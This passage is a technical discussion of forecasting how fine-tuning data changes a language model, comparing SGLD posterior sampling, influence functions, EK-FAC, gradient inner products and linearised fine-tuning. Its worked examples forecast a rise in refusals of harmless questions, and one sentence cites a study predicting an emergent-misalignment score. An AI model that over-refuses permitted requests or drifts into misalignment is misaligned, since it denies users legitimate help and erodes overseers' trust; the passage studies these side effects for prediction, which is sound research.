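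A chain that starts at w* may never wander that far in practice, so Hitchcock and Hoogland tested how well samplers work near a trained solution. They had the samplers estimate the local learning coefficient, because algebraic geometry gives its exact value for deep linear networks. The coefficient measures how quickly the volume of nearby weights with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold approaches the minimum. If the loss is shaped like an ordinary bowl, the coefficient is half the number of weights, and flat directions make it smaller. Multiplying nβ by the average rise in loss along the chain gives an estimate of it.

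They compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights. Every sampler could get the right answer on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD and a similar method based on the Adam optimiser were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. The researchers prefer RMSProp-SGLD partly because it fails visibly when the step is too large, with huge estimates and spikes in the loss. On a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without any obvious warning.

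This is good evidence that local sampling can recover real features of the loss, but weaker evidence that its forecasts are accurate. A perfectly flat direction, independent of the others, adds nothing to the average rise in the old loss, so a sampler could move much too little along it and still get the learning coefficient right. But the loss on new data may change along that direction, and the forecast would then be wrong.

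### A finite dataset in place of the true distribution

The identity for a data shift uses the average loss over the training distribution q, but the sampler uses only n examples from it. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, proved that the covariance from the sample is a consistent estimate of the covariance for q when nβ grows without limit and β shrinks to zero. This means that the probability of an error above any fixed size goes to zero. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the average error does too. Setting β = 1/log n makes nβ grow and β shrink as required. For a million examples, β is then about 0.07 and nβ about 72,000.

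The one-weight model shows why a small β helps. Half of its old examples are −1 and half are +1, so the average of n random examples differs from zero by about 1/√n, which shifts the centre of the posterior by the same amount. The posterior's width is 1/√(nβ), so the shift is √β times the width. The choice of sample therefore moves the posterior by about its own width at β = 1, but by only 6% of its width at β = 0.004.

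The theorem is reassuring mainly because it allows flat directions, but it leaves several gaps in practice. It assumes that the loss equals its own power series around each point, which rules out the kinks in ReLU networks. It also assumes exact draws from the posterior, and Elliott and Murfet explicitly set aside the errors of SGLD. Finally, the theorem controls the covariance, but the forecast multiplies the covariance by nβ, which grows. The forecast slope converges only if the error in the covariance shrinks faster than 1/(nβ), which the theorem as stated does not guarantee. In the one-weight model the error does shrink fast enough, and the slope is off by about 2/√n, or 2% with 10,000 examples.

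The settings used in practice may also be far from the theorem's limit. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 300 with 74,508 training examples, so β was about 0.004, which is comfortably small. But γ was 50,000, so the prior's pull towards w* outweighed the data in every direction with curvature below about 167. In the theorem, the prior is fixed and its influence fades as nβ grows.

None of this matters if the developer only wants to reweight the existing examples, because the identity is exact for a finite dataset and the only errors come from sampling.

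### What it costs

The usual point of comparison is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a standard way to approximate the classical influence function in large networks. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. EK-FAC approximates this part with the Kronecker product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these two matrices gives the inverse of the approximation. EK-FAC also corrects the approximation's eigenvalues.

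EK-FAC treats each layer separately, so it ignores curvature that links layers, and it covers only linear and convolutional layers. More data cannot remove these errors. The sampling method avoids them, but it has the sampling errors described above.

EK-FAC requires a large initial computation, part of which grows with the cube of the layer width, but one can save the result and reuse it for new questions. The sampling method needs no such preparation, but it must run the model on all the training and test examples of interest at every draw, so its computation is proportional to the number of draws times the number of examples.

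For an image classifier with about 2 million weights, Kreer and colleagues found EK-FAC about five times faster than sampling. For the largest language models they compared, with up to 2.8 billion weights, sampling was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. The second comparison favored sampling because it used only 400 training sequences and 18 test sequences, while the preparation for EK-FAC used a million examples and a memory-saving option that moved some of the work off the GPUs. With many more test sequences, EK-FAC's preparation would add less time per sequence. Sampling still has a clear advantage for questions about single tokens, because one run of the model on a text gives the losses on all its tokens.

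Developers may care more about how sampling compares with simply running the fine-tuning. At the speed-comparison settings, the sampler computes gradients on 4 × 500 × 32 = 64,000 examples, not counting the computation needed to record losses. That is about three passes through the 21,000 examples that Lu and colleagues used in their refusal experiment. For one small fine-tuning set, sampling can therefore take more computation than the training whose effect it is meant to predict. It becomes worthwhile when the same draws can be reused for many predictions, for example to find which of a thousand candidate datasets has the smallest side effect.

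Recording the losses takes a lot of computation when the developer wants a susceptibility for every example in a large training set. Wang and colleagues did this to reweight the training data of their reward model, which has 9 billion parameters. With 4 chains of 100 draws, they evaluated nearly 30 million pairs of answers. The measurement took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, or more than ten days on a machine with eight of them.

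## Whether real training behaves like sampling from the posterior

SGLD adds noise chosen so that its weights follow the local posterior. Ordinary fine-tuning gets its noise from the random choice of examples for each batch, and it ends with a single network. For the posterior's response to apply to such a run, training must continue until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The noise must be equally strong in every direction and at every point, like thermal noise. The weights must not keep circulating around the minimum, a requirement called detailed balance. The run must also stay in the low-loss region where the sampler measured the fluctuations.

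Real training routinely breaks the two conditions on noise and circulation. This harms the forecast less than one might expect, and less than flat directions do.

### What SGD settles into

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the distribution of weights that SGD reaches at a constant learning rate. They assumed that the gradient noise is Gaussian and independent of the weights, that the steps are small, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl with no flat directions. Under these assumptions, the weights move like a particle on a spring that receives random kicks.

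Take one direction with curvature λ. Let α be the learning rate, m the batch size and c the variance of a single example's gradient. Each step shrinks the distance from the minimum by a fraction αλ and adds a kick of variance α²c/m. The two effects balance when the variance of the weight is

V = αc/(2mλ).

If we ignore the pull γ, the posterior has variance 1/(nβλ). This equals SGD's variance in every direction if c is the same in every direction and nβ = 2m/(αc). With a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 10 and c = 20, SGD would sample a posterior with nβ = 100. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives the same condition in matrix form, requiring the covariance of the gradients to stay constant and be proportional to the identity matrix.

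Mandt and colleagues showed how to correct for differences in c between directions. Under their assumptions, SGD samples the exact posterior (with β = 1) if it multiplies each gradient by 2m/n times the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. The full matrix is far too large to use with a language model. Common optimisers such as Adam instead divide each weight's gradient by roughly the square root of its typical squared size, which only partly corrects for the differences in c.

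In a test with linear regression on wine-quality data, the covariance of SGD's weights closely matched the theory's prediction. But Mandt and colleagues warn that their assumptions often fail early in training, while the weights are still moving towards a minimum.

The loss can level off long before the weights settle, as Gross, Raulf and Räth observed in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023). In a nearly flat direction, a weight can be far from its final value and still add almost nothing to the loss. By their formula, when a large linear model has only 4% more training examples than weights, its weights settle about 2,500 times as slowly along the flattest direction as along a direction of average curvature. Many fine-tuning runs are also too short for the weights to settle.

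There is less reason to worry that the weights will leave the region when the change to the data is small. Mandt and colleagues note that the time noise takes to carry the weights out of a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier.

### Why minibatch noise is uneven

Gross and colleagues studied a model simple enough to show where minibatch noise comes from. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and trains on squared error. The gradient for one example is then the model's error on that example times the input. Minibatch noise is the difference between the average gradient over a batch and the average over all the data.

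This noise is larger in directions along which the inputs vary more. The curvature in a direction is the average squared input along it, so the steep directions are also the noisy ones. A direction along which the inputs are always zero has neither curvature nor noise. With many more examples than weights and some random error in the labels, the noise covariance becomes proportional to the Hessian. Then c is proportional to λ, the two cancel in the formula for V, and the weights fluctuate equally in steep and flat directions, whereas in the posterior they would fluctuate less in the steep ones.

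The noise depends on position because the errors change as the weights move. Where the model fits every example exactly, every gradient is zero, so the noise disappears. Gross and colleagues show that this happens when the model has more weights than examples. The weights eventually stop moving, even if the labels contain random errors. With more examples than weights, those label errors prevent the noise from disappearing, and its dependence on position near the minimum is negligible for typical learning rates.

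In language models, the noise persists throughout pretraining because nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty. It can fade during fine-tuning if the model makes many passes over a few thousand examples and comes close to fitting them all.

Adding a second layer makes the mismatch with the posterior worse. In the two-layer linear networks that Gross and colleagues analysed, the weights fluctuated *more* in steeper directions, a pattern other researchers had already observed in trained networks.

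### What uneven noise does to the forecast

Suppose a loss has two directions, with curvatures 1 and 100, and the observable φ and the loss difference ΔL both have slope 1 along each. A data shift of size h changes the loss along a direction with curvature λ from λw²/2 to λw²/2 + hw. This moves the minimum from 0 to −h/λ, so φ changes by −1/λ per unit of h. SGD fluctuates around the minimum whatever the shape of its noise, so its average moves at this rate too.

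We can forecast this response with the rule −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL), using either fluctuations sampled from the posterior at nβ = 100 or the fluctuations of SGD itself, which have a variance of 0.001 in both directions.

| Curvature | Actual response of SGD's average | Forecast from the posterior | Forecast from SGD's own fluctuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.1 |

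SGD's fluctuations give a forecast ten times too small in one direction and ten times too large in the other, and no value of nβ corrects both. The posterior gives the correct forecast for SGD even though SGD does not sample from it. A developer should therefore run a separate sampler rather than rely on weights saved near the end of training. Evidence that SGD violates the fluctuation–dissipation theorem does not by itself refute a forecast made with SGLD.

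This fix works fully only for a quadratic loss and an observable φ that is linear in the weights. If φ is nonlinear, its average also depends on how widely the weights spread, and SGD's spread responds to the data differently from the posterior's. For instance, new examples with conflicting gradients can raise the gradient variance c without changing the curvature, which widens SGD's spread but leaves the posterior unchanged. If c rose by 10% in the example above, the steeper direction would add 0.005 to the average loss. That is small, but such increases could add up over the many directions in a large network.

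### Circulating weights

A distribution can stay constant while the things it describes keep moving in a loop. On a busy roundabout, the number of cars at each point can stay steady while they all travel in the same direction. Detailed balance rules out such loops by requiring moves from any state A to any state B to be as frequent as moves from B to A. SGLD satisfies detailed balance when its steps are small.

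SGD can violate it when the noise in two directions is correlated and their curvatures differ. In the analysis by Gross and colleagues, the circulation term for such a pair is the covariance of their noise multiplied by (λ₁ − λ₂)/(λ₁ + λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the curvatures. This factor is 0.8 for curvatures of 9 and 1, and zero for equal curvatures.

Circulation and uneven noise undermine the same step in the proof of the identity. The weights of a settled run have some density exp(−U(w)), and the proof requires U to be nβ times the loss, apart from the prior. The data shift adds exactly nβhΔL to U only if this holds. For any other U, the same calculus gives a slope of −Cov(φ, dU/dh), but finding dU/dh requires a model of the optimiser as well as the data.

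Gross and colleagues trained linear networks with 100 inputs on artificial data with noisy labels. When the examples only slightly outnumbered the weights, the fluctuations departed clearly from detailed balance. With about twice as many examples as weights, detailed balance was a reasonable approximation. At about 100 examples per weight, the fluctuations were essentially equal in all directions.

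Results on real data are similar. In *Fluctuation-dissipation Type Theorem in Stochastic Linear Learning*, Han, Park and colleagues (2021) trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten letters (EMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Once the weights had almost reached the optimum, they recorded tens of thousands of successive settings. The largest entry of the circulation matrix was 12% of the largest entry of the noise matrix for digits, 9.6% for photographs and 4.5% for letters. MNIST has 60,000 training images, or about 100 for each of the 576 pixels left after cropping, so the digit result fits the finding that circulation is weak when examples are plentiful.

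Han and colleagues also confirmed, up to an overall constant, a relation between the size of the fluctuations, the curvature and the noise. They call it a fluctuation–dissipation relation, but it concerns a single settled state and holds with or without circulation, so it doesn't test how training responds to new data. The relations in Sho Yaida's 2018 paper *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* don't test this either. As Han and colleagues describe them, they use only the fact that averages stop changing once training has saturated. They therefore apply to networks of any architecture, but they can't show whether those networks respond as a posterior would.

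### More weights than examples

In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) analysed how a linear model's weights respond over time to a small push. The model learns from the noisy labels of another linear model, and the numbers of weights and examples grow together in a fixed ratio. Their theory agreed with simulations of the training and test errors.

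If there are fewer weights than examples and no penalty on the weights, the theorem holds exactly, and the effect of a push decays at the rate that the natural fluctuations predict. If there are more weights than examples, the theorem fails because part of the effect never decays. The lasting fraction is 1 minus the ratio of examples to weights, or one half when there are twice as many weights as examples. This is also the fraction of directions in which the data leave the loss flat. The model's starting point has a permanent effect in those directions, so the model never reaches an equilibrium independent of where it began.

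These results seem to conflict with those of Gross and colleagues, who found broken detailed balance in models with slightly *fewer* weights than examples, probably because the two studies concern different fluctuations. Li and Goldenfeld let the learning rate go to zero. In that limit, minibatch noise in their model without a penalty changes only the speed of training, and the size of the fluctuations depends on how far the starting weights are from the true ones. Gross and colleagues kept the learning rate finite and studied the jitter that minibatches cause. Unlike the posterior's fluctuations, neither kind has a size set by nβ.

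Forecasting is hardest along the flat directions. In Li and Goldenfeld's model, a push that continues indefinitely keeps the average weights moving at a constant speed instead of shifting them to a new stable value. With real new data, the drift stops once the model fits the new examples, however little they count in the loss, as in the earlier example with weights u and v. The forecast avoids unlimited drift because the Gaussian around w* keeps the weights near w*. Li and Goldenfeld also found a finite long-run response once they added a penalty on the size of the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so it may move the weights more or less along these directions than the forecast assumes.

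### Evidence that training chooses solutions much as a posterior does

The case for the approximation is stronger for the functions that networks compute than for their weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared the probability that SGD ends at a particular function, meaning a particular set of answers, with that function's probability in the Bayesian posterior. Both probabilities were for the same network and training set, given zero training error. They correlated well across several standard networks and datasets. A tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the posterior probability, and SGD mostly found those functions. The paper concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", with smaller differences that depend on the optimiser.

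This comparison avoids the objection about uneven noise because it counts only the total probability of all the weight settings that give the same function. However, it concerns the full posterior and networks trained from random starting weights, while the forecast concerns a short distance around one trained model. It also compares probabilities on fixed training sets, while the forecast depends on how those probabilities change when the data change. Suppose the posterior gives an average refusal rate of 30% and SGD gives 33%. These rates are close, but the gap between them is as large as the three-point rise in the earlier refusal example. The forecast of that rise is still right if the gap stays the same when the data change, but the study did not test whether it does.

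### Forecasting the spread of outcomes

Even if a forecast is right on average, the developer's single run may turn out differently. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims to predict the whole distribution of outcomes over runs. In its framework, an example can matter because removing it changes either the average outcome or how much the outcomes vary. In one small regression task, removing a certain example barely changed the average prediction but sharply increased the variation between runs.

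Their most direct method tracks, throughout each training run, how the current weights would differ if one example had slightly less influence, so it does not need a posterior. Each training step updates this difference using the curvature of the loss on the current batch, and adds a term from the example's gradient if the batch contains that example. Shifting each run's final weights by the difference recorded for that run predicts the spread of the weights across runs after retraining. The method requires access to the training runs, while SGLD needs only the trained model and some data.

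On a concrete-strength dataset, the forecast outcomes were closer than the original outcomes to those of actual retraining, in both mean and overall distribution. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the researchers used influence functions to select examples whose removal should make the runs more alike without changing the average much, and retraining confirmed this.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved two theorems that support first-order forecasts without requiring a bowl-shaped loss. The first assumes that SGD's learning rate shrinks towards zero and that training converges to one of possibly many minima. The recorded sensitivity then converges to the classical influence function plus a part along flat directions. The noise need not resemble heat, because it fades, leaving only the movement of the minimum. In the concrete experiment, the two estimates had a correlation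 of about 90% late in training, and the flat part hardly affected the predictions. The second theorem starts from a posterior without a prior and lets the sampling strength grow without limit. The influence function then gives the best small shift for turning samples from the old posterior into samples from the new one.

Both theorems make assumptions about flat directions. The first assumes that the gradient of the reweighted example's loss has no component along them, and the second assumes that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum. A training example can easily meet these conditions. If a direction is flat because moving along it changes none of the model's answers on the training set, it doesn't change the answer on that example either. New refusal pairs need not meet the conditions, because the old loss never included those pairs. The theorems therefore support predictions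 about removing old data better than predictions about adding data of a new kind.

The fluctuation–response identity can forecast a change in spread as well. Using the squared distance of φ from its average as the observable gives

rate of change of Var(φ) = −nβ Cov((φ − ⟨φ⟩)², ΔL).

But this is the variance within the local posterior, which covers weights near one trained model. It may differ from the variance between training runs, which also depends on the optimiser's noise and, when training starts from scratch, the random starting weights.

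The spread also makes forecasts hard to check. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions seem to fail at predicting the effect of removing a single example mainly because that effect is tiny compared with the differences between runs. A small data shift can have the same problem. If the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 3-point rise at two standard errors takes about 22 runs on the old data and 22 on the new mixture.

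### Whether a checkpoint has a reproducible response

A forecast made from a checkpoint, a saved state of a training run, can succeed only if the response depends mostly on that checkpoint and not on the random choice of later batches. Truong (2026) tested this in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* by training small one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, where the sum wraps round to zero at 97. The test used 114 checkpoints from twenty fresh runs.

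The disturbance was a pulse of weight decay, the part of the optimiser that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Truong tripled it for 200 steps and then restored it. He continued training from each checkpoint three times with the pulse and three times without. He paired each run that had the pulse with one that didn't, and used the same sequence of batches for both, so they differed only in the pulse. The response was the difference between their test losses, on a logarithmic scale.

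Reliability is the share of the variation in responses that comes from differences between checkpoints rather than between repeated continuations, after removing effects shared by a whole run. It was 0.934 after 500 steps (95% confidence interval 0.894 to 0.967). The ratio of the two test losses typically varied by a factor of about 1.25 between repeated continuations and about 2.3 between checkpoints.

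Reliability then fell to 0.594 after 1,000 steps and 0.531 after 2,000. The differences between checkpoints grew, but the differences between continuations grew much faster. At 2,000 steps, even a perfect forecast from the checkpoint would therefore explain only about half of this variation in single responses. A developer comparing two datasets also cannot use identical batches for both, which adds noise.

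A reproducible response can still be hard to predict. Truong computed 15 measures of each checkpoint's weights, internal representations and optimiser state. On a larger set of runs, after accounting for the losses and the size of the weights, these measures explained at most 17.5% of the remaining variation in response within runs. He did not try loss covariances from a posterior.

The experiment perturbed the optimiser, not the data, so it does not test the forecast for a data shift. It also used models that were still learning their task. Test accuracy 500 steps after each checkpoint was below 1% in 61% of cases. A fully trained language model that receives a small amount of new data might respond either more or less reproducibly than these models did.

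## Short fine-tuning runs and forecasts from gradients

Most fine-tuning runs stop long before the weights settle. By the end of a short run, the weights may have finished moving along the steep directions of the loss but barely started along the flat ones. The posterior's response describes where both movements would end, so it can greatly overstate the effect of a short run. A better forecast has to account for the run's length.

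### A forecast for a run of given length

Suppose training stopped exactly at a minimum w* of the old loss L, and L is quadratic near w*, with Hessian H. Now add another loss, with a small weight ε, whose gradient at w* is g. For a data shift, ε is h and the added loss is ΔL. Since L has zero gradient at w*, g is then the gradient of the new-data loss.

Let the training time s be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. When the steps are small, gradient descent follows a smooth path called gradient flow. With δ for the distance moved from w*, the path obeys

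dδ/ds = −Hδ − εg.

The added loss pushes the weights away from w* with a constant force −εg, and the old loss pulls them back more strongly the further they go. (The curvature of the added loss contributes only terms of order ε², so a first-order forecast can ignore it.) Along a direction with curvature λ, the solution that starts from δ = 0 is

δ = −εg · (1 − exp(−λs))/λ.

Adding up the directions gives the change in the observable φ after time s:

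change in φ ≈ −ε g_φᵀ H⁻¹(1 − exp(−Hs)) g,

where g_φ is the gradient of φ. In a perfectly flat direction, the factor (1 − exp(−λs))/λ equals s.

For very short runs, the factor is close to s in every direction, and the forecast becomes −εs g_φ·g, a scaled inner product of two gradients. For very long runs, the factor approaches 1/λ, which gives the classical influence function. The posterior covariance approximates this long-run formula if nothing holds the weights near w*.

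Take two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.01, a run of length s = 10, and slopes of 1 for both φ and the added loss. The change in φ per unit of ε, with the minus sign left out, is:

| Curvature | After time s = 10 | At equilibrium | Gradient inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 10.5 | 101 | 20 |

The steep direction has reached equilibrium, but the flat one has covered less than a tenth of the distance to equilibrium and would need a run about 30 times as long to cover 95% of it. Equilibrium fluctuations are 100 times as large in the flat direction as in the steep one, so a forecast based on them is almost ten times too large overall. The gradient inner product is nearly right in the flat direction but ten times too large in the steep one, because it leaves out the pull of the old data.

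### Matching the posterior to the run

The pull γ in the local posterior can correct most of this error, because the damped factor 1/(λ + γ/(nβ)) levels off in flat directions much as the factor for a short run does. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the two factors behave alike if the damping equals 1/s, where s is the learning rate times the number of steps. For the local posterior, this means setting γ = nβ/s.

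In the example, γ/(nβ) should be 0.1. The factors are then 0.91 and 9.09, which total 10.0, close to the true 10.5. For any positive curvature, the damped factor is at most 23% too small.

The wrong γ can also make the forecast much too small. Baker and colleagues used γ/(nβ) = 10, which corresponds to a run of length 0.1, such as 1,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001. For the run of length 10, their settings would give a total of 0.19, about 55 times too small. They did not choose these settings to forecast a particular run, but a developer who wants a forecast in percentage points would have to choose settings that match the run.

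The match applies to plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so a single value of s does not describe the run. A closer match would need a different pull on each weight.

### When a gradient is enough

For a very short run, a developer can skip the sampling and compute two gradients, that of the probability of refusing a harmless question and that of the loss on the refusal pairs. If their inner product is negative, a small step of gradient descent on the refusal pairs makes the model more likely to refuse the question.

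This forecast also covers runs on the new data alone, where h = 1. For any h between 0 and 1, the training gradient at w* is h times the new-data gradient. While a run is too short for curvature to matter, its effect is proportional to hs, so a run at h = 1 has the same effect as one 20 times as long at h = 0.05. In a longer run at h = 1, the old data no longer pull the weights back, and the effect depends on the curvature of the new-data loss.

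*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives an exact version of the gradient forecast. Under gradient flow, the gain in a test text's log-probability equals the inner product between the gradients of the test text and the training text, integrated over the whole run. A forecast made before training assumes that this inner product keeps its initial value. Steps of finite size add a further error that grows with the square of the learning rate.

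With Adam, the forecast can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the gradient of the training loss for three weights is (3, −1, −1), and φ has slope 1 along each. The inner product is 1, so a small step of gradient descent lowers φ. Adam's first step changes all three weights by the same amount, lowering the first and raising the other two, so φ rises. The correct first-order formula applies Adam's rescaling to the training gradient before taking the inner product with the gradient of φ. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) makes the same point about signs, and warns that gradients aligned at the start of a run need not stay aligned.

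But they sometimes stay aligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a first-order estimate at the starting weights predicted changes in a misalignment score about as well after 375 steps as after 20.

Sampling still has an advantage for observables that jump, because their gradients are zero almost everywhere.

### Linearised fine-tuning and the lazy regime

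All these gradient forecasts assume that the gradients change little as the weights move. Linearised fine-tuning makes this assumption true by replacing the network f with its first-order expansion around the starting weights w₀:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀)·(w − w₀).

The linearised network is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the input x. Its training depends on the neural tangent kernel, which for two inputs x and x′ is the inner product ∇f(x, w₀)·∇f(x′, w₀). The kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. If a network's kernel hardly changes during training, the network is in the *lazy* regime and the linearised version describes it well. In the *rich* regime, the network learns new internal features and the kernel changes substantially.

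A network whose output is the product of two weights, uv, can be in either regime. If both weights start at 10 and rise to 10.05, the output increases by 1.0025, close to the linear forecast of 1. If both start at 0.1 and rise to 1, the output increases by 0.99, but the linear forecast is only 0.18. The kernel, u² + v², grows by about 1% in the first case and by a factor of 100 in the second.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks built from such products. The fine-tuning regime depends on the size of the weights before *pretraining* and on how that size differs between layers. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network refine its pretrained features during fine-tuning. The same initialisation choices affected how well image classifiers and small transformers generalised after fine-tuning.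 A small learning rate therefore does not guarantee lazy fine-tuning.

*Predicting Training Time Without Training* (Zancato, Achille and colleagues, 2020) used a linearised network to predict how many steps fine-tuning would need to reach a given training loss. With squared error and large batches, its loss is a sum of terms that decay exponentially, each at a rate set by one eigenvalue of the kernel. For a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on small subsets of several image datasets, 95% of the predictions were within 13% of the true number of steps for gradient descent and within 20% for SGD. The predictions took 30 to 45 times less computation than the training. Training loss is probably easier to predict than a side effect, which can depend on directions that hardly affect the training loss.

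In *LQF*, Achille, Golatkar and colleagues trained the linearised network itself instead of using it to predict ordinary training. They replaced the usual loss with squared error, used a variant of ReLU that lets some negative signal through, and rescaled the gradients to allow for differences in curvature. The resulting loss is exactly quadratic, so a closed formula gives the change in any prediction when one training example is removed. Across a range of image tasks, the median error was 12% higher in relative terms than with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 47% higher for an earlier linearisation method. Developers can therefore make fine-tuning predictable by training this way, but they lose some accuracy.

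### Do language models stay in the lazy regime?

Researchers disagree about whether language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear. Malladi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning can behave linearly under certain conditions, including a meaningful prompt. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites this work as evidence that language-model fine-tuning is nearly linear, whereas *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) cites it as confirming that this is not always the case. A 2025 workshop abstract, *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization*, also reports that a linear approximation does not always capture the fine-tuning of large language models well.

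Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to keep fine-tuning in the lazy regime by penalising the squared distance from the starting weights, just as the Gaussian in the local posterior does. They proved that, with a penalty of strength γ, the weights move a distance of at most C(1 − exp(−γt))/γ by time t, where C is a constant. This bound never exceeds C/γ, whereas without the penalty it keeps growing with t. The proof assumes squared error, gradient descent and a network that is smooth near its starting weights.

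They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The two tasks were judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linearised counterpart.

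| Penalty strength | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

In these tests, the penalty narrowed the gap but did not close it, so fine-tuning came closer to the lazy regime without fully reaching it. On SST-2, weak penalties widened the gap, and the strongest one reduced it by 39%, although the weights moved only about a ninth as far. A strength of 10 had little effect on accuracy in either task, but a strength of 50 lowered it by five percentage points on CoLA.

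Small weight changes are weak evidence that training is lazy, because they can still change the kernel a lot. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) therefore measured the kernel directly and found that it moves early in fine-tuning, by an amount that depends on the task. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel's size changes but its directions stay very stable. If only the size changes, the model still follows the path that the initial kernel predicts, but at a different speed. A forecast could then identify and rank the side effects correctly but misjudge how large they will be after a given number of steps.

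The method of training may matter too. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is rewarded when an automatic check accepts its answer. Linearisation often approximated the trained language models well, and their internal features changed little. Training improved them mostly on problems they already handled well. Long training on hard problems could enable them to solve more, but it could also make them worse at easy problems, which the researchers attribute to the features moving further from where they started. If that is right, gradient forecasts will be least reliable when fine-tuning has to teach the model something it can barely do.

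### Starting from a network that has not converged

The finite-time formula assumed that the old loss has zero gradient at w*. If it has some other gradient g_L, the weights would keep moving even without new data, and the change in φ becomes

−g_φᵀ H⁻¹(1 − exp(−Hs)) (g_L + εg).

The g_L term is the effect of training for longer, and the ε term is the effect of the new data. The formula for the data shift therefore still predicts the difference between two equally long runs, one with the new data and one without. Predicting the model's total change requires both terms.

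In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) used a similar distinction to explain why classical influence functions often fail to predict retraining. They divided the mismatch into five parts. Three arise because influence functions estimate something other than the result of retraining: retraining may start from scratch, has no penalty for moving away from the trained weights, and continues training that had not finished. The other two are errors in the estimate, one from the first-order approximation and one from solving the Hessian equations only approximately. The first three dominated in every neural network they tested.

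They then defined the quantity that influence functions do estimate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the trained network changes when one example's weight in the loss is reduced, with penalties for moving the parameters and for changing the predictions on the training data. The second penalty amounts to replacing the training labels with the network's own predictions, so the network has nothing left to learn from them and no longer drifts.

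For networks trained on handwritten digits, they removed 20 random examples one at a time and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual changes. The correlations were:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Trained further from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
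| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, correlations of about ±0.2 are common even between unrelated quantities, so many of the values in the first two columns mean little. The PBRF correlations are high enough to show that the first-order calculation itself was accurate for removing one example.

Fine-tuning starts from the trained weights, and stopping early limits how far they move, much as the PBRF's distance penalty does. A short run therefore resembles the PBRF more than retraining from scratch does. But fine-tuning on a mixture still uses the old labels, so the drift remains. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF for large language models, partly because it is well defined even if a network has many equally good solutions or has not finished training.

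### Following the optimiser's steps

A more direct approach, called unrolled differentiation, is to differentiate the whole training run with respect to the weight on an example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' method for predicting the spread of outcomes is one form of this. Unrolled differentiation needs neither an equilibrium nor a minimum, and it accounts for the learning-rate schedule and when each example appeared. However, it takes a lot of computation and memory. As far as Bae and colleagues knew in 2024, nobody had applied the exact calculation to a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

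Their approximate method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. The effect of an example within its own segment follows the finite-time formula. In a direction with curvature λ, each later segment multiplies that effect by exp(−λs). With s = 10, a later segment erases almost all of the effect where the curvature is 1 but preserves about 90% of it where the curvature is 0.01. A later round of fine-tuning can therefore preserve much of an earlier side effect along flat directions.

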